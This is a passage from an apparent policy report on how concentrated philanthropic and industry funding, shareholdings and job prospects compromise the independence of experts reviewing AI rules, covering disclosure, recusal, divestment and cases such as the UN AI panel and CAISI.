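| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Several donors |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | Various |
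| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

These numbers are rough. Coefficient's figures include grants for other catastrophic risks, such as pandemics. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures cover everything it supports, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which used grantees' websites to classify them, put AI's share at 86%. Some money appears in two rows because one funder passed it to another. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's guess, and by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of its grants for what it calls AI resilience.

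AI companies could soon give much more than these funders. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KQED. A month earlier, the company had committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). At the listing price, those shares are worth $75 billion. If the fund paid out 1% a year, it would give away more than every funder in the table gave in 2025.

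The seven founders have also pledged 80% of their own equity. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in donation matching, and that the company matched early hires' donations three to one. Olson puts the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion. Much of this wealth will go to causes unrelated to AI policy, and nobody knows how much will go to the people who write or review rules. Anthropic says the new fund won't use its shares for lobbying or political giving, but that would still allow it to pay for policy research. The fund is a limited liability company, so outsiders will depend on Anthropic to say where the money goes.

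Governments fund the same experts, sometimes together with the companies. The UK AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund of more than £27 million for research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. A researcher with a grant from the fund could truthfully report government funding without mentioning that some of the money may have come from a company. In the United States, AI Forge, a joint programme of the Defense Department's research agency and the National Science Foundation, offers university teams about $1.5 million for a year.

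In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. The head of Coefficient expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. This dependence is probably too weak to affect one reviewer writing one report, but it is more serious for the field as a whole. A scandal that halved the value of AI shares would cut many reviewers' budgets just when governments most wanted reviews.

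### Measuring concentration

*Funding concentration* is the degree to which a field's money comes from a few sources. The usual measure squares each funder's share and adds up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is the chance that two dollars picked at random came from the same funder. Its inverse, 1/H, is the *effective number of funders*, the number of funders giving equal amounts that would produce the same concentration.

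The measure also works for a review panel. Suppose that six of ten reviewers depend on grants from one foundation, two on grants from a second, one on a third and one on a fourth. The shares are 60, 20, 10 and 10%, so H is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42. The panel has four funders, but the effective number is 1/H, or about 2.4.

Manifund's figures give these results for the field:

| Calculation | H | Effective number of funders |
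|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 2025, counting only Coefficient's main AI fund ($324 million) | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| 2026, as expected | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 2026, with Moskovitz's gifts through other funds moved to Coefficient's row | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | 0.42 | 2.4 |

Coefficient gave 72% of the 2025 total, so the eight funders that year were equivalent to fewer than two of equal size. Its expected share for 2026 is 54%. Funding is becoming less concentrated, but half of that change comes from the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is a stake in one of the companies under review. A field can gain funders while becoming more dependent on the AI industry, so the industry's share of the money is worth calculating separately.

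The measure also misses people who help more than one funder decide where its money goes. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences, which funds academic research on AI safety. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons. Lightcone's other evaluators include Zvi Mowshowitz, one of Anthropic's sharper critics, and Scott Alexander, whose blog, Astral Codex Ten, backed SB 1047. They advise on money from donors including Tallinn and Moskovitz. So asking both Mowshowitz and Alexander about an AI bill wouldn't provide two unconnected opinions.

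### How money affects what experts say

Few funders tell experts what to write, and they rarely need to.

Companies can choose which researchers to fund. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers who already hold convenient views and leaves them alone. Suppose 100 researchers are split evenly over a rule, and a company funds 20 of the 50 who favour it. If the money lets those 20 publish three papers each while everyone else publishes one, supporters write 90 of the 140 papers, or 64%. A legislator who counts papers will think most experts favour the rule, even though nobody has changed their mind or written anything dishonest.

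Funders also choose which questions people study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite Coca-Cola, which paid for research on the link between sitting still and obesity. Even if the research is sound, it draws attention away from sugar. Philanthropic funders have priorities too, and state them openly. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research rather than through applications. In September 2026 it invited founders to start new AI safety organisations, listed the ones it wanted, and said it would automatically filter out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks. Donors have every right to do this, but someone who wants to study how an AI rule affects small firms or the police has to find money elsewhere.

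Standards of evidence can also change with the question. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that researchers at Meta, studying whether its platform improved well-being, accepted results with a *p*-value below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than one time in ten. Studies of Facebook's effect on the 2020 election, on which Meta collaborated, used a much stricter test. In one of them, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump. The raw *p*-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after a correction for testing many outcomes, and the researchers reported no significant effect. The correction is good practice, but it meant that a finding of harm was rejected at a *p*-value that would have been accepted for a finding of benefit in the well-being study.

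This paper bases its argument on chosen examples, most of them from social media, so it can't show how often any of this happens. The examples do show that funders can influence a body of research without asking anyone to falsify anything.

**Self-censorship** is the hardest effect to detect, because nobody can look up a report that its author decided not to write. The financial pressure behind it is sometimes visible. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation over the recipient's public statements, which it called "objectionable" and "disturbing". The fund may have had good reason, but other grantees will still have noticed that what they say in public can affect their income, and they may not know which statements would.

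**Career paths** extend a funder's influence beyond its current grantees. A newcomer can take a course from BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, get up to $200,000 from BlueDot to change careers, and then join a research group that Coefficient supports. Coefficient also gave BlueDot a $25.6 million general grant in 2025 and handed it Coefficient's own career-transition programme the next year. Such a person may owe most of their career to Coefficient's money without ever having applied to Coefficient. They may also hope to work there one day.

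All of this encourages a shared outlook. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined this outlook in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), a qualitative study of the community's online forums and career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good), the long-term future and threats to human survival have merged into one epistemic community. Its methods of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other, and its members have since spread into companies, universities and policy organisations.

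The study explains well how people who have never met can arrive at the same assumptions. But it had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the agreement comes from money. People who already worry about AI are the most likely to read the forums and apply for the grants. Economists and climate scientists also train, hire and fund one another.

### What medicine has measured

The best figures on sponsorship come from medicine, where researchers can compare thousands of similar studies. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug or device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors.

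Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked, based on 25 of the papers. If 50 of every 100 other studies reported this, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, based on 29 papers. Only four papers compared findings on harms, too few to show a difference either way.

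The usual quality checks did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of them and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who got the treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. Readers of a sponsored review should therefore start with the findings and draw their own conclusions.

The closest match in AI policy is a company that pays for an assessment of its own model. Like a drug maker, it sells the product and gains from a good result. AI evaluators have fewer safeguards than medical researchers, who must usually register a trial in advance and say what they will measure. So the bias may well be larger, though nobody has measured it.

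The comparison with manufacturers is weaker for a foundation that pays for research on AI rules. Coefficient doesn't sell rules, and it won't lose revenue if a reviewer finds one useless. But it has a view about which rules are good and it picks its grantees, so selection is a reasonable worry. The 1.27 figure can't tell us how large that effect is. The review was also observational, so part of the gap may exist because manufacturers sponsor trials of products they already expect to work. A foundation may likewise fund research on the policies it finds most promising.

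### The dispute over the Horizon fellows

In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a new non-profit that places technology experts in government and think tanks. Politico found that by autumn 2023 Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for each of the three senators closest to the majority leader on AI legislation. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI. A 1970 federal law allows non-profits to pay the salaries of such fellows.

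Two ethics specialists objected to the arrangement. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest. He said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws or brief legislators where the funder's backers might gain. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought it seemed designed to hide where the money came from. He wanted full disclosure, and asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for congressional foreign-policy staff through a supposedly separate foundation.

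Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme had no policy goals, did not select people for their beliefs about AI risk and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the funder had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Both noted that other groups, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows in Congress. Levine denied that money motivated Open Philanthropy or its funders, and Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy.

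In their replies, Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not say how much it had spent on fellows since the first grant. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but also said that the programme valued "ideological diversity".

Stretton was right that there was a conflict of interest, since the term covers ties that aren't financial. Open Philanthropy wanted Congress to take catastrophic risk seriously, and it paid people who advised Congress on AI. Its links to Anthropic were personal as well as financial. One of its senior staff sat on the company's board, though Levine said he had no financial interest in it, and its former chief executive had married Anthropic's president. But Stretton's remedy, if applied evenly, would stop a scientific association's fellow from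 working on a research budget, and Congress would lose expertise that others pay for. Skaggs's remedy would require much less, because Horizon's website already said where its fellows worked and left out only the amounts and the original donor.

Politico did not identify any clause in a bill that a fellow had changed for Open Philanthropy's benefit, so the case for capture is much weaker. The researchers who criticised the network most strongly were worried about its effect on legislators' attention. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought that a focus on human extinction would distract legislators from bias, misinformation and privacy. That concern would remain even if Moskovitz gave away his profits, as he has promised.

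### The opponents' donors

The money behind opponents of AI rules can be traced the same way, often in fewer steps. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Wealth from OpenAI therefore funds both AI safety work, through the company's foundation, and campaigns against AI regulation, through its president.

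Intellectual opponents have donors too. Before joining the Trump administration, Dean Ball worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. The industrialist Charles Koch's foundations have long supported the centre. Koch's money is linked to Ball's argument against a central AI regulator much as Moskovitz's is linked to CSET's research.

Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that advocates of regulation have built political funds of their own. Public First, a network on the safety side, opposed Leading the Future in a Democratic primary in New York. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that supporters of the safety candidate, Alex Bores, spent $19 million and lost. Federal law requires political funds like these to name their donors, but non-profits that run issue advertisements can usually keep theirs secret, and both sides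 have used such non-profits.

The reporters who uncover these ties may also have a sponsor. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, found that a group close to the AI safety movement was paying for coverage of AI. A commissioner who relies on a news story should therefore check who funded it.

### The case for the big funders

Defenders of Coefficient say that hardly anyone else would pay, and Manifund's table supports them. Coefficient gave $409 million in 2025, while the other funders listed gave $157 million combined. Without Coefficient's money, many of the people now able to review an AI rule would be doing something else. Zwetsloot made a similar point about Congress, which he thinks should employ its own experts so that fellowships like Horizon's become unnecessary. Anyone who wants the big funders to leave the field has to say who would replace them, and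 the most likely candidates are the AI companies.

This is a good defence of making the grants, but it doesn't make two people with the same funder independent of each other. Coefficient itself wants more donors, and argued in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that new ones could support groups that Good Ventures, its largest partner, is badly placed to fund.

A second defence is that the funders also pay people who disagree with them. Levine said many of Open Philanthropy's grantees did not share its concern about catastrophe. The Survival and Flourishing Fund consults a panel of outside organisations about disputed grants, though the panel can only advise. One member is the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank friendly to the technology industry.

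Whether this amounts to paying for criticism depends on what the critics are free to attack. Leicht, who wants AI safety rules, complains that a few advocacy groups dominate the field's work in Washington and have committed it to one strategy. In summer 2026, prominent safety groups rejected a federal bill that would have strengthened oversight of frontier AI, because it would also have overridden many state laws. One group ran advertisements against a sponsor. Leicht admits liking the draft, and the groups may have been right to oppose it. But a legislator who wanted a safety organisation to defend the compromise had few to choose from, and Leicht blames this partly on the money coming through so few channels.

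Grant records are better evidence than a funder's word that it tolerates criticism. A reviewer can look for grantees who published something the funder plainly didn't want to hear, such as evidence that a favoured policy doesn't work, and check whether the funder renewed their grants. One renewal proves little, because funders can support a mild critic just to look tolerant. If several critics attacked the funder's main assumptions and kept their funding, their colleagues have good reason to think they could do the same.

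## Declaring interests and deciding who must step aside

Grant databases and tax returns show only the ties that somebody has recorded. They won't show that a reviewer owns $50,000 of shares in Anthropic or is waiting to hear about a job at OpenAI. The commissioner has to ask reviewers about such interests and then decide how to handle them. The options, from mildest to most severe, are to keep a declaration on file, publish it, require recusal, have the reviewer sell their shares, impose a waiting period, or exclude the reviewer altogether.

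### What to declare

A declaration form for an AI review should cover the past four years or so and ask about:

- shares and share options, including a partner's, with a rough value
- salary, including pay from an employer who has granted leave
- grants to the reviewer or their team, with the end dates
- consultancy, including unpaid advice and free access to models or computing power
- expected jobs, meaning offers, applications and serious conversations
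- earlier public positions on the rule, its predecessors or the tests it relies on

A shareholding can be a trivial interest or a large one, depending on its value. If a rule would cut a company's value by 1%, a reviewer with $5,000 of its shares would lose $50, while one with $2 million would lose $20,000, probably more than the fee for the review.

Disclosure forms often leave out jobs that experts expect to take, although a future employer may have more influence than a past one. Since 2015, the European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, has required experts to tell it if they plan to take a job in the drug industry, and it then restricts their work. AI companies and researchers often discuss jobs, so someone reviewing AI safety policy should declare any approach about a job as well as a signed contract.

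Institutions differ on how to treat positions an expert has already taken. The World Health Organization (WHO) asks its experts whether they have testified on the subject or held an office in which they defended a view on it. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, treats a strongly held opinion as bias, and as a conflict of interest only if the person stands to gain from it. For AI rules the WHO's approach seems better, because many of the likely reviewers have already campaigned for or against an earlier version of the rule. But the usual response to a known opinion should be to add a reviewer who disagrees rather than exclude the one who holds it.

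### The UN panel and its private declarations

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members to keep doing so after their appointment. An earlier draft by the United Nations (2025) only encouraged disclosure, but it mentioned "perceived" conflicts, which the final text does not. The final text also doesn't specify who should review the declarations or whether anyone should publish them, though it calls for donations to the panel to be public.

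At the panel's first meeting in March 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told members that conflict-of-interest safeguards would help keep their advice impartial and trusted (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The United Nations' *FAQ* gives the same assurance, based on disclosure and on members serving in a personal capacity.

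Some ties are visible without any declaration. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counted four members whose main job is at a big American technology firm. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists staff of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. At least seven more members work for, run or founded other businesses, including the founder of Alibaba's cloud division.

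The first public dispute over a member's interests also came from outside. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that Ukraine abstained from the vote on the appointments and objected to Russia's nominee, saying he helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. The nominee, Andrei Neznamov, is managing director for "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank, a narrower job than Ukraine's description suggests. With a published declaration, delegates could have argued about his actual role.

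In a preliminary report released on 1 July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them, and that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The panel said policymakers face an evidence dilemma, because by the time there is good evidence of a danger, it may be too late to act. It also found that the institutions needed for independent assessments of AI "remain embryonic". The panel presented all this as a broad consensus but did not expect any member to endorse every point.

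A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the panel had not shown it was independent. Some of their complaints are stronger than others.

Under the founding resolution, the Secretary-General had to support the panel within existing resources. When a journalist pointed out in February that the UN had none, Guterres said he was sure there would be many ways to find funding (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). The donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on technology wealth. The panel named them but didn't disclose the amounts, the conditions, or which gifts were cash and which were staff or services, so readers can't tell whether one of the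 four paid for nearly everything.

They were also right that the report contained no declarations of interest by individual members. This mattered more because the panel had played down its disagreements. Its mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, and 40 experts from so many countries and employers must have disagreed about something. If the company employees had pressed for gentler wording about companies, nobody outside the panel could tell from the published text.

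Their complaint about priorities is weaker. They thought the report put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first, matching some prominent members' research interests, and covered existing harms too thinly. But half of its eight main findings are about unequal access to AI, damage to shared facts, and human rights. Its risk summary begins with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and deepfakes, and covers catastrophic risk later.

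Tucker and colleagues also asked whether governments could filter the panel's findings. The United Nations says the findings don't need its review or approval. By comparison, governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line.

The critics disclosed their own interests. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the critics' lab has grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation. Tech Policy Press, which published them, added that it had received money from the Omidyar Network. These two short notes contained more information about the critics' interests than the panel's report did about its members'.

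In September, the newspaper Byline Times reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed. It also reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

One such tie, which anyone can trace, links Yoshua Bengio to Anthropic through his donors. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa and is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safer AI. LawZero started in 2025 with money from donors including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Tallinn led the 2021 investment in Anthropic, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main backer, also took part. Bengio doesn't gain directly when Anthropic's value rises, so the tie is a weak reason to expect him to favour the company. It is a better reason to expect him to share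 his donors' view of which risks matter most, though he may well have held that view before they gave any money.

The UN's acknowledgement was less damaging than it sounds, because a conflict of interest doesn't prove bias. How the UN handled the conflicts matters more. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), a post about Bengio's many roles, describes the panel as an example of handling them well. By Kahl's account, the declarations were assessed before nomination and remedies, including recusal, were agreed where necessary. If so, the UN did more than its critics had assumed. But outsiders still can't see whether, for instance, the Meta employee stayed out of the passages on companies like Meta.

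### Who gets to read the declarations

Tucker and colleagues compared the panel with three older institutions, which handle declarations quite differently.

| Body | Who can see an expert's interests |
|---|---|
| UN panel on AI | UN officials |
| IPCC | A standing committee, in confidence |
| WHO | The organisation, which discloses interests before meetings and in reports |
| EMA | Anyone, through a searchable database of individual forms |

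With private disclosure, the commissioner learns about the ties, which is enough for some remedies. It also takes little effort and encourages candour. A scientist who has applied for a job without their employer's knowledge may tell an ethics officer but not disclose it on a website. But outsiders have to trust whoever reads the form.

Confidentiality is less risky at the IPCC than at the AI panel because the IPCC publishes the comments on its drafts along with the authors' replies, which gives readers another way to catch a biased chapter. The IPCC's member governments also set its conflict-of-interest policy in plenary. Oweke points out that the AI panel's founding resolution left such rules to the panel's own leaders (two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs), who therefore write the rules that cover their own interests.

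The EMA's approach best suits a panel that includes company employees, and Tucker and colleagues recommend it. They also want a standing committee that can require recusal, because listing interests in a database doesn't stop members with conflicts from taking part. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has time to set one up, since its *Preliminary Report* page says the next annual report is due in May 2027.

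### A disclosure that readers can use

Most published disclosures are a single sentence saying that an author has consulted for certain firms. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) went much further by stating which of its recommendations could make which authors richer. RAND, a research organisation, wrote the July 2026 paper with people from several companies, and it covers how to secure AI systems.

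Three authors work for Irregular, which tests AI models and audits security for AI companies and governments. Two of them founded it and own shares. According to the disclosure, several recommendations, such as standards for testing and auditing AI companies, could expand the market for Irregular's services, and Irregular's researchers helped to design the interviews and the workshop behind the paper. Another author, who worked on the paper while at RAND, co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. Frameworks for governing agents could help to sell those tools.

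Five of the paper's ten highest-ranked priorities match something in this statement: permissions for AI agents, public-private partnerships, auditing protocols, formal verification and a risk framework for agents. These priorities could still be right. Outside experts produced the ranking, and the people who founded a company that audits AI security presumably already thought such audits mattered. But by comparing the statement with the ranking, readers can see which five priorities to check against other sources.

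RAND gave the peer reviewers the full statement before they began. It asked them whether the method could favour the authors with conflicts and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. It also required them to have no financial interest in organisations the recommendations could affect.

The questions probably did more good than the statement alone. RAND cites research showing that reviewers become more critical when they know about authors' conflicts. But in a randomised trial of about 1,500 manuscripts at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and colleagues found that reviewers who saw the authors' disclosures gave much the same ratings as those who didn't. RAND's reviewers had a specific task, unlike the journal's.

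The statement doesn't mention that one author works for Palo Alto Networks, a large security vendor; readers learn this only from the list of affiliations. It also doesn't cover the interests of the experts whose rankings the paper reports. Even so, disclosure with a targeted review was a reasonable remedy, because the paper only makes recommendations. If the same people had been writing a binding audit standard, Irregular's founders should have stayed out of the parts that would create customers for them.

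### When disclosure backfires

In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, disclosing conflicts of interest made the effects of biased advice worse, even though disclosure is supposed to help readers discount such advice.

The researchers divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. The estimators saw jars of coins briefly and from a distance, guessed the coins' value, and earned more for accurate guesses. The advisers could study the jars closely and sent each estimator a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when their estimator was accurate. Others earned more when their estimator guessed too high, and the researchers told half of these advisers' estimators about this incentive.

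| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4. Estimators became more suspicious, guessing about $6 below the advice instead of about $3, but not enough to offset the added exaggeration. They earned less when they knew about the conflict, and their advisers earned more.

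The researchers suggested that advisers may have inflated the numbers because they expected estimators to discount them. Advisers may also have felt free to exaggerate once the estimators had been warned.

An expert reviewing a bill would probably exaggerate less than an anonymous student advising on coins, because the expert has a reputation to protect. The estimators' difficulty is more likely to apply here. A legislator who learns that a reviewer owns shares in OpenAI still doesn't know how far off the review is or which paragraph is affected. RAND's statement helps readers find the affected parts because it connects each interest to particular recommendations.

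Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain showed in 2013 that disclosing a conflict can also make people feel more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure fell when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private. A commissioner should therefore publish reviewers' interests itself instead of leaving reviewers to announce them at a meeting.

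Readers can also discount sound work too much when its authors disclose an interest. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of made-up drug trials, varying each trial's quality and stated funder. The doctors trusted industry-funded trials less, whether or not the trials were rigorous. Opponents of a good AI review could use an honest disclosure to discredit it.

But disclosure can also change behaviour before the advice begins. In experiments published in 2014, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and more refused when they would have to disclose it. This may be the best argument for telling candidates early that their interests will be public. Someone who is about to accept a consultancy may decide against it, while someone who has held shares for five years can only report them. Disclosure therefore works best when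 the expert can still avoid the tie, or when someone with power over the review reads the form and acts on it.

### Recusal, and what drug committees show

Recusal keeps a person out of the decisions that their conflict of interest affects, but lets them work on other parts of the review. Most evidence on whether recusal is needed comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose committees of outside experts vote on whether to recommend drugs.

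Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings of these committees from 2001 to 2004. At least one person disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of the members stepped aside. The researchers recounted the votes on particular drugs without the people who had conflicts. Support for the drug fell at most of those meetings, but the majority outcome never changed.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter later studied votes by nearly 1,400 committee members over 15 years and compared them by type of financial tie. Members with no ties voted for a drug about 52% of the time. The figure was 63% for those with ties only to its maker and 84% for those who sat on an advisory board only for its maker. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors showed no such bias.

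Both studies are observational, and a company may invite people onto its advisory board because they already like its drug. Still, the gap between 52% and 84% is large. The recount is reassuring only for large groups, because the other members of a committee of a dozen can outvote one biased colleague. Many reviews of AI rules have one or two authors.

Pham-Kanter's finding about competitors applies to some AI reviews but not others. If a reviewer of Anthropic's risk report has worked for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, those ties may balance out, since the companies are rivals. They won't balance out in a review of a law that makes all three pay for audits, because the companies share an interest in a weaker law. A reviewer with ties to all three may have more reason to want one than a reviewer with ties to a single company.

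Recusal removes some expertise from the review, and on a small panel it can leave nobody who understands the question. Recusal also has to begin early enough. Kahl describes a British example, again involving Bengio. In July 2025 Bengio joined the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, the research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. The fund later awarded LawZero up to £697,756 over 21 months for a project he leads.

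In October 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what interests the board members had declared and who had stepped aside. The government answered that the board plays no part in choosing grants, but didn't mention declarations or recusals. Keeping the board out of grant decisions is a stronger safeguard than asking Bengio to leave the room for one vote, but Kahl notes that advisers may also influence a programme's priorities before anyone applies. The fund announced the board and opened its first call on the same day, so the board may have had no say in that call. In reviews, too, sitting out the discussion of a test is too late if the reviewer has already helped decide which tests to cover.

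### Selling the shares

Some interests are too broad for recusal. A reviewer who owns part of a company that gains from a whole bill would have to step aside from all the useful work on it, so the reviewer has to sell the stake or leave the review.

Dan Hendrycks co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models and protects them from attack. He held shares in it while the lobbying arm of his Center for AI Safety was sponsoring SB 1047. The bill would have required audits of large models, so critics argued that he was promoting a law that would bring his company customers. In July 2024, after the news site Pirate Wires publicised the connection, he said he would give up his shares, and he challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same.

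Giving up the shares was a suitable remedy because he no longer stood to profit from Gray Swan's growth, but he did so only after legislators had been considering the bill for months. The bill file listed the sponsors but not what the people behind them owned. The file does weaken the accusation in one respect, because it shows that a legislative committee proposed requiring the audits.

A sale doesn't change what an expert believes or end their other ties. Hendrycks still thought advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and he has advised Elon Musk's company xAI for a symbolic salary of one dollar, without shares. Musk endorsed SB 1047 that August. An arrangement like this removes nearly all the financial interest, but the relationship should still be declared.

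Selling shares can be expensive for the owner, especially in a young company whose shares have few buyers. The US government lets its own officials postpone the tax on a required sale if they reinvest in approved assets such as diversified funds, but outside reviewers don't get this help. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 should make sales easier for its former staff, once any temporary ban on selling has passed. A commissioner can now reasonably insist that reviewers of a rule on frontier AI sell their shares.

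For an unpaid position, the equivalent is resignation. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, left the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano left the same trust in April 2024, when he joined the AI Safety Institute.

### Waiting periods, exclusion and the Burns case

A waiting period lets a tie weaken before someone takes part in a review. At the European Medicines Agency, most interests lead to restrictions for three years after they end, while someone who led a drug's development at a company is permanently barred from assessing that drug. After three years away from AI work, a reviewer may have lost the knowledge that made them worth asking, since a researcher who left a laboratory in 2023 has no inside knowledge of the models of 2026. US federal employees must normally stay out of specific matters involving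 a former employer for one year. That period is a better compromise for AI, provided that the reviewer has also sold any shares.

Excluding experts with conflicts of interest is the surest remedy, but it also wastes the most expertise. In 2007, Congress ordered the FDA to allow fewer exceptions for committee members with conflicts. A study for the agency that year had found that the members who needed exceptions tended to be more expert. Congress removed the limit in 2012, after complaints that the agency was struggling to fill its committees.

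Collin Burns was treated more severely than anyone else discussed here. A former Anthropic researcher, he became director of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, in April 2026 and was out of the job after four days.

Burns would have had a real conflict of interest, because CAISI tests Anthropic's models and CAISI's director influences which tests the centre runs and how it describes the results. As director, he would have dealt with former colleagues. If he still held Anthropic shares, federal law would have made it a crime for him to work on matters that affected their value. Recusal would also have been awkward, since Anthropic is one of the few companies whose models CAISI most needs to test, and a comparison with a rival's model affects Anthropic as well.

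But each of these problems had a milder remedy. He could have sold any shares and left decisions about Anthropic to a deputy for a year. Christiano had joined the same centre, under its earlier name, from a position closer to the top of Anthropic, and resigning from the trust had been enough. Still, a year without authority over one major company would seriously limit a director, and a careful official might have concluded before appointing him that someone else would be better.

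The timing of Burns's removal is hard to defend. His work at Anthropic was publicly known, so if it disqualified him, it did so before his first day. Either nobody assessed his interests properly, or the objection was to something other than a conflict that recusal could manage. The month before, David Sacks had been publicly mocking the movement of Biden's AI staff to Anthropic, and a director who had worked there was an obvious political target, though this doesn't prove that he was removed for political reasons.

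Removing Burns cut one tie to Anthropic, but it also showed later directors how quickly they can be dismissed. The removal would have protected independence if the government had applied a written rule, set in advance, that also excluded recent employees of OpenAI, Google and xAI. Without such a rule, it probably did more harm than good, because the next director has more to fear from the officials who can dismiss them than from a former employer.

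## Choosing reviewers and paying them

Even after a commissioner excludes everyone with a disqualifying tie, most of the remaining candidates probably know one another. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading companies and the evaluators those companies hire. They quote a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, that this could produce an ideological "monoculture". A commissioner who pays ten reviewers from such a pool may get the equivalent of fewer than two independent opinions.

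### What a panel is worth

The earlier formula put the variance of a panel's average at σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*], where ρ is the correlation between reviewers' errors. For *m* unrelated reviewers it would be σ²/*m*. Setting these equal and solving for *m* gives the *effective number of reviewers*:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

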